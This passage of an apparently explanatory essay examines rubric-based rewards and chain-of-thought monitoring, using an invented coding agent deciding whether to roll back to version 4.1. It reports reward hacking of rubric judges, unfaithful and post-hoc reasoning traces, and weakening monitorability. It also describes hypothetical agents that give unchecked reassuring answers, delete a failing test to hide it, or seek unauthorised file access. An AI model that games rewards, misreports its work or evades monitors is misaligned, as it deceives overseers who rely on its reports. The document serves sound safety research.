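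Unanswered questions raise another difficulty. The table counts them as failures, which pushes the agent to write something about every question, even when the step is plainly good. If we leave them out of the calculation, an agent can answer the one easy question and score 1. A compromise would be to give 1 for a favourable answer, 0 for an unfavourable one and 0.5 for no answer. A search for security warnings that has a 10 per cent chance of finding one then scores 0.9 on average, so the agent gains by searching. But if the library has a bad history and the chance is 60 per cent, searching scores only 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 for not searching. The agent would learn not to search in the cases where it most needs to. Changing the value of a missing answer won't fix this, because the problem is that the reward favours good news.

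The length of the list matters too. If we treat step 2 as an argument from position to know, one missing answer costs a third of the reward, compared with a sixth under expert opinion, but the agent has fewer answers to find. It could also learn to phrase its steps to fit one of the many schemes that have no questions. Centring the marks, as in FaithMed, removes the benefit of choosing an easier list, because the average mark on every question becomes zero. It still matters whether we then add the marks or average them. An agent that beats the average by 0.25 on each question gets 1.5 from a list of six and 0.75 from a list of three if we add, but 0.25 from either if we average. (Zhang and colleagues' formula adds the marks, while their description of the implementation mentions an average.)

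A simpler protection, following the medical example, would be to choose the list of questions based on what the agent does rather than how it words its reasoning. Relying on an outside source would always prompt the questions about sources, and changing a version would always prompt those about side effects and alternatives.

### How models exploit rubrics

The agent that writes six reassuring answers is a made-up example, but models do exploit rubric rewards. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, a set of health questions with a rubric for each, using smaller OpenAI models as judges. The training reward rose, while the share of the rubric that the answers satisfied fell, according to three stronger judges. The training judges often gave credit for a criterion when the answer contained none of the information it required. In step 2, the equivalent would be marking "Did the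 maintainer test 4.1?" as answered when the trace never mentions a test.

A better judge fixes only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a medical experiment in which a strong judge applied the rubric during training. Afterwards, frontier models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used a rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent when they judged without one. The trained model had improved on the rubric's criteria and got worse at things the rubric left out. Walton's lists could be exploited in the same way, because they cover only typical failures.

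The way the criteria are combined can also do harm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models on detailed medical rubrics and held out a second set of criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether an answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. With the rubric criteria and training method held fixed, the usual way of combining marks raised the rubric score, but the models did worse on the doctors' criteria than before training. The paper proposes a conjunctive rule, under which success on some criteria cannot make up for failure on others. For step 2, this would stop five good answers from outweighing a serious security warning. But it would also make the judge's errors more harmful, since one wrong mark could fail a good step.

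*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It had a model write five answers to each of 18 difficult tasks without seeing the rubric, then selected the answer with the highest rubric score. In the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the selected answer was never dishonest. The other five tasks had no honest answer to select. Rubrics may therefore be safer for choosing among finished answers than for training, where the model has thousands of attempts to discover what the judge will accept. The study did not measure training.

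Researchers are also trying to prevent or detect the problem. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gives the judge known biases to detect when a model begins to exploit them.

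Another approach is to replace the theorist's list with one drawn from errors that models have made. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, had a language model describe the errors in a model's wrong solutions. In one experiment this gave about 250 errors for each subject. A judge first picks out the keywords that fit a trace, then checks only the errors filed under them. Training with rewards based on such lists raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 5.5 to 15.2 per cent. The score reached 10.5 per cent when the rewards came from a judge without a list, and 16.1 per cent when they came from a program that checked answers. In software repair, the model's success rate with the lists rose only from 0 to 2.5 per cent, or two problems out of 80.

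A list like this could contain the question missing from Walton's. If full disks had caused earlier failures on the build server, the list would include "Did the agent check for free disk space?" But Weir and colleagues used the correct solutions to find out which traces had failed and why. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, too, rubrics worked better when the model that wrote them had seen a reference answer. A decision such as going back to 4.1 may have no reference answer.

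### Paying for evidence

The most direct remedy for reassuring answers is to reward an answer only if the agent can back it with a retrieved document or tool output. In the revised reward for step 2, each of the six answers scores 1 if a source in the agent's record supports it, whether or not the answer is reassuring. A missing answer scores 0, and an unsupported answer scores −1. We average these scores, then add 1 if the conclusion fits the evidence or subtract 1 if it is stronger than the evidence supports.

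| What the agent does | Answers | Conclusion | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes step 2 and nothing more | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Adds six reassuring answers without checking | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Checks four, finds no problem, calls 4.1 probably safe | 0.67 | +1 | 1.67 |
| Checks four, finds a warning, decides not to rely on 4.1 | 0.67 | +1 | 1.67 |
| Checks four, finds a warning, calls 4.1 safe anyway | 0.67 | −1 | −0.33 |

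An agent now does worst by giving reassurance without checking, and it loses nothing by finding a problem. The judge also has an easier task. It no longer has to find out whether the maintainer tested 4.1, only whether the page the agent cites contains the test results. The program that runs the tools must keep the log, because an agent that could write its own entries could invent the evidence as easily as the answers.

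An agent could still choose checks that are unlikely to find a problem. For example, it could search for "4.1 stable release" and truthfully report that it found no warnings. One FaithMed criterion addresses this by requiring the search to contain the terms that would settle the question, which here might be "4.1 security vulnerability". The agent might also run dozens of quick checks to increase its reward, so the reward should include a penalty for time spent. And if all the attempts in a group use the same trick, comparing them will not reveal it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues saw a harmless version of this. They penalised answers that were longer than others in their group, but the average answer still grew from 780 to 1,078 words because all the answers grew together. A fixed penalty for unsupported answers would avoid this problem only if training did not afterwards subtract the group's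 average.

The mark for the conclusion is the hardest to automate. A grader must decide whether four answers and two gaps justify "probably safe", which is the kind of defeasible judgement the reward was supposed to teach. Developers could avoid this problem in training by building cases where they know the truth. For example, they could plant a real fault in half the releases, leave signs of it where a careful agent would look, and have a program compare the agent's conclusion with the facts. The questions would guide the agent's search, and the comparison would show whether the search had worked. However, the agent would practise only on faults the developers had thought of, so it might still install a copy of 4.1 that someone had tampered with in a new way.

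## Could critical questions help to monitor models?

Unlike a training reward, which shapes what a model will write in future, a monitor has to judge what the model is doing now. The *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), states that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and strategies that nobody approved. The coding agent's decision to go back to version 4.1 could involve any of these, and critical questions help with some more than others.

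### Three questions about one action

A monitor that reads the agent's trace may need to check whether the stated argument is good, whether that argument produced the action, and whether the agent's goal is acceptable. Three invented cases show how the answers can differ.

| What the agent does | Is the argument good? | Did it produce the action? | Is the goal acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames the upgrade because of its timing, and goes back to 4.1 for that reason | No | Yes | Yes |
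| Cites test results and a search that found no warnings, but would have gone back to 4.1 whatever it found | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wants the failure to vanish from the report, sees that deleting the test would achieve this, and deletes it | Yes, as a means to its goal | Yes | No |

Walton's critical questions are designed to test arguments, so they suit the first case best. In the second case, the argument has no fault for them to find. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) warns that a model that gives a coherent reason for a choice may be generating a rationale rather than identifying the source of the decision. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) similarly distinguishes the earlier steps in a trace that would justify a later one from those the model actually relies on.

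*Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends watching traces for the intent to misbehave, and the third case is the closest match. A critical question from the scheme for practical inference can help here too: which other goals might conflict with the agent's? Hiding a failure conflicts with the team's interest in working software. But the monitor can use this question only if the trace states the agent's goal and someone has told the monitor which goals the team accepts.

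### Can models defend their reasoning?

Daan Henselmans, Derck Prinzhorn and Arno Libert ran the most direct test so far of critical questions as a check on models' reasoning. For *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, they gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas, all chosen because no action was clearly right. The test has four stages:

1. The model reasons about the dilemma, then gives a verdict and justifies it. The researchers separate the trace from this public justification and put each through the remaining stages.
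2. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, names the main scheme in the text. It chooses from 13 schemes that the researchers had selected for moral argument, or from about 45 others if none fits. It then rewords the scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score each answer on the three parts of cogency (acceptability, relevance and sufficiency), then score the whole defence on the same three. A defence fails if it gets the lowest mark on any of them.

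The scores depend on how well the model defends its verdict, not on which verdict it reaches, so scoring needs no answer key. In the table, the average score runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Assessments that found a failure | Average score | Same scheme in trace and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.89 | not measured |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.80 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.79 | 78.5% |
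| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.80 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.75 | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.83 | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large | 12.8% | 0.74 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.71 | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.79 | 62.5% |

Most models defended their arguments well. Their answers were almost always relevant, and when a defence failed, it was usually because the reasons were insufficient. Henselmans and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that models only imitate moral argument and would be unable to defend what they say when questioned.

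The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6 per cent of cases, and people settled the other 352. Since most defences passed, much of this agreement could be chance. If each judge had failed 18 per cent of the defences, the overall failure rate, κ would be about 0.65. The judges disagreed most often about Claude's defences (29 per cent) and Llama's (30 per cent), and these two models account for two-thirds of all failures. If each judge failed about half of these two models' defences, κ for them was only about 0.4. Some of the disagreement about Llama had a technical cause, because Llama often left out the marker between its reasoning and its answer, and the software then treated its whole reply as reasoning.

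Value-based practical reasoning, in which an action serves a goal that promotes some value, was the main scheme in about 72 per cent of traces and 67 per cent of justifications. Argument from consequences accounted for about 8 per cent of traces and 16 per cent of justifications. The trace and the justification used the same scheme in only 58 to 80 per cent of dilemmas, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that models shift towards whatever is easiest to defend in a short public statement. If so, a monitor that read only the justifications would overestimate how often the models reasoned from consequences.

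The models also defended their traces slightly better than their justifications. The difference was at most 0.037 on any part of the scoring, but the average was higher for the trace for all eight models whose reasoning the judges could read.

### What a good defence leaves open

The model writes its defence after it has reached its verdict, so a high score shows that the model can argue for what it wrote, but not that the trace led to the verdict. To separate the two, researchers could give the model a trace that argues for the opposite verdict, tell the model that the trace is its own, and ask the same questions. If it defended that trace equally well, the scores would mostly measure skill in debate. The study did not include this test. Henselmans and colleagues do point out that, in another of their studies, the same models failed tests of whether their moral verdicts were coherent, so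 a model may be able to defend a verdict without holding a stable one.

The comparison of schemes depends on a single judge, Claude. As we saw earlier, people and models often disagree about which scheme an argument uses, and the researchers do not report how often Claude would give the same text the same label twice. Some of the apparent changes of scheme may therefore be due to inconsistent labelling. The agreement figures are also inflated because one scheme dominates. If the labels on the trace and the justification were unrelated, both would still be value-based practical reasoning in about 48 per cent of cases (0.72 × 0.67), which is not far below the agreement figure of 58 per cent.

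The result that traces are easier to defend than justifications is also uncertain. Models could see both the trace and the justification when defending the trace, but only the justification when defending the justification. The researchers have not tested how much this extra information helped. For Claude and Gemini, the "trace" was a summary supplied by the developer, and such summaries can misrepresent the original. GPT-5.4's trace was encrypted, so the judges could score only its justifications. An outside monitor would have the same problem with any model whose developer does not release the full trace.

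Hedging is the most serious difficulty for a monitor. Defences with weak grounds used words like "might" and "perhaps" 13.4 times per thousand words, compared with 8.8 times in the others, although the weakest and strongest were about equally long. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their position in only 2.1 per cent of assessments. More often, they qualified a claim after a question had challenged it. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish a justified qualification from an evasive one.

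Suppose a monitor asks the coding agent whether the maintainer tested 4.1. The best reply may be "I can't find any test results, so 4.1 may not be safe." This reply weakens the agent's original claim and could lower its score, but the monitor needs this information before the agent changes versions. A monitor that raised an alarm at every failure would interrupt Claude on more than half of its decisions and GPT-5.4 on one in a hundred, although the study does not show that Claude's verdicts were worse.

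A monitor could avoid this by treating a qualification as new information about the action, not as a failed defence. It would pause the version change until the agent had found the test results. Self-contradiction is a clearer warning, because in all 144 assessments where a judge found a self-contradiction, the defence as a whole also failed to deal with the questions.

### Did the trace produce the answer?

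To find out whether a trace is faithful, researchers change or remove part of it and observe what the model does next. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the influence of each step in mathematical traces by small Qwen3 models. They had the model continue 50 times from the point before a step and 50 times from the point after it, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. The difference is the step's advantage:

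A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is everything written before the step, a is the step, V is the probability of reaching that answer before the step, and Q is the probability after it. Suppose that 20 of 50 continuations sampled before the coding agent writes step 1 go back to 4.1, and 45 of 50 sampled afterwards do. Step 1 then has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. It strongly influenced the decision, although the full disk shows that the timing of the upgrade proved little.

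It is hard to tell from the text which steps are influential. In one geometry problem, a model twice wrote, in very similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time made no difference, but the second time it found a sign error, and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52 to 94 per cent. Language models did better than a simple baseline at identifying influential steps, but fell well short of the best possible score. A model trained for the task did reasonably well on traces with wrong answers but poorly on traces with right ones. A monitor with time to question only a few steps may therefore choose steps that had no effect on the action.

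However, a step with a low advantage may still matter. If the agent would have blamed the upgrade in every continuation, writing step 1 at this point would barely change the probabilities, even though the decision depends on that diagnosis.

Other experiments change the model's internal state. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had models look up chains of two to six facts about invented names. For each step, they ran a second version of the problem in which that step had a different result. They then copied the model's internal activity at that step from the second run into the original run, and checked whether the final answer changed to the one the altered step implied. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed this way for 76.9 per cent of steps, compared with 11.3 per cent when they copied the same activity to a random place. Most of the steps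 the model wrote therefore affected its answer.

The more common test, which edits the text of a step, gave a higher result of 88.2 per cent for the same model. Text editing may exaggerate faithfulness because the model can read the edited step and follow it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on only 54.8 per cent of its steps, and on 30 per cent when a problem had six lookups. These were artificial deductive tasks in which each answer depended on the one before. An agent that already leans towards a decision when it starts to write may depend much less on its stated steps.

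Two other studies found that models settle on an answer early. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked how strongly models favoured each answer as they reasoned. Models often moved from tentative guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the end of the trace, and later steps did not change its probability. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55 per cent with little loss of accuracy. If step 1 settles the coding agent's decision, questions about steps 2 and 3 could still expose bad arguments, but those arguments would not have determined the decision.

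*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) predicts a model's final answer from its internal state before the model writes any reasoning, and changes the answer by altering that state. Models pushed towards a wrong answer in this way wrote traces with false premises, conclusions that did not follow, or both. Critical questions and fact-checks could catch many of these traces, but only because the arguments are bad. A model that has settled on the right answer in advance can often write a good argument for it, which would pass these checks.

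### How training affects the link

Much of today's training rewards models only for a correct final answer, and developers might hope that this teaches them to use their reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using two measures.

*Causal importance* compares the model's answer after the full trace with its answer when the trace stops early. Let p_k be the probability of the final answer after the first k of the T tokens (words or parts of words) in the trace, and let p_T be its probability after all of them. The measure is

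CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where the sum runs over every k from 1 to T, and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the coding agent is 90 per cent likely to go back to 4.1 before it writes anything, and remains so throughout, the causal importance of its trace is zero.

*Sufficiency* measures whether the trace is clear enough for another model to work out the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the trace, then show the rest to a second model, once with the original question and once without. The trace is sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times.

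After Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle, the causal importance of its reasoning trace had fallen on 19 of them and the trace's sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The model apparently didn't need the trace on some puzzles. Where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without reasoning was about five points more accurate on average, but the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate where either measure ended high.

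Training can repair the link between trace and answer. For eight puzzles on which both measures had been close to zero, the researchers trained the model first on a few worked explanations from a stronger model and then on final answers. The table gives approximate values after the second stage.

| Worked explanations | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
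| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Adding either measure to the reward, without any worked explanations, also generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. The models were small (at most 7 billion parameters) and started without training in extended reasoning, so the figures may not hold for the systems that most need monitoring.

Neither measure tests whether the argument is good. The coding agent's three steps could score well on both, because they make it obvious that the agent will go back to 4.1, and the agent may actually base its decision on them. Rewards like these could make a trace a better guide to the agent's reasons, but a monitor would still have to ask whether an overnight upgrade was good evidence of what broke the test.

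### A less complete record

Recent tests suggest that traces are becoming a less complete record of how models reason. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from UK AISI's pre-release tests of leading models that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. OpenAI relies on indirect measures that it describes as imperfect, such as how well a model can solve problems without writing out any reasoning.

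An incomplete trace can lead a monitor that uses critical questions to make two kinds of mistake. If the agent checked the disk's free space without mentioning it, the monitor will raise a false alarm about a missing check. If the agent acted for a reason it never wrote down, the monitor will approve an argument that had little to do with the action.

Developers may be able to slow or reverse this trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method for training models to reveal more in their traces about what they will do. The method restored much of the lost monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. In ordinary models, it improved monitors' predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks.

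### What a monitor can learn by asking

A monitor that questions the stated steps can find a conclusion stronger than its evidence, a check the agent left out, an answer that contradicts an earlier one, or a stated goal that the team would reject. It can also find false premises if it can read the server's records. A typical monitor already has some of this information, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as one AI agent reviewing another's actions as well as its reasoning text.

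A bad argument is a reason to pause whether or not the trace is faithful. If the only stated case for going back to 4.1 rests on the timing of the upgrade, nobody has yet given the team a good reason to go back. A good argument can justify the action even if the agent had another motive. If the maintainer's tests were thorough and nobody has reported a security hole, 4.1 is a reasonable choice tonight. But the team cannot conclude that the agent will choose well next time, because it might go back to 4.1 whatever it finds, even after someone discovers a hole. Records of the kind Chang and Chang propose, which they compare to an aircraft's flight recorder, would help investigators see which argument the agent gave, but not whether the agent acted on it.

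Critical questions could still help with this, because they identify facts that ought to change the agent's decision. The team could run copies of the agent on a test server and vary one such fact at a time. Suppose the agent goes back to 4.1 in 18 of 20 runs when the maintainer's tests passed. If that falls to 3 of 20 when the tests failed, the results matter to its decision, but if it falls only to 17, they hardly matter, however prominently the trace mentions them. The team would need to observe only the agent's actions, so this method would work even if the trace were encrypted.

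This kind of experiment would take many more runs than reading a trace does, and the agent might behave differently on a test server. It would also reveal only the influences that someone thought to vary. If the agent chooses 4.1 because that version gives it access to files it should not see, varying the test results may show that something other than safety affects the choice, but not what. To find out, the team would have to check which files the agent opens after the change, or think of removing the access and see whether the agent still chooses 4.1.
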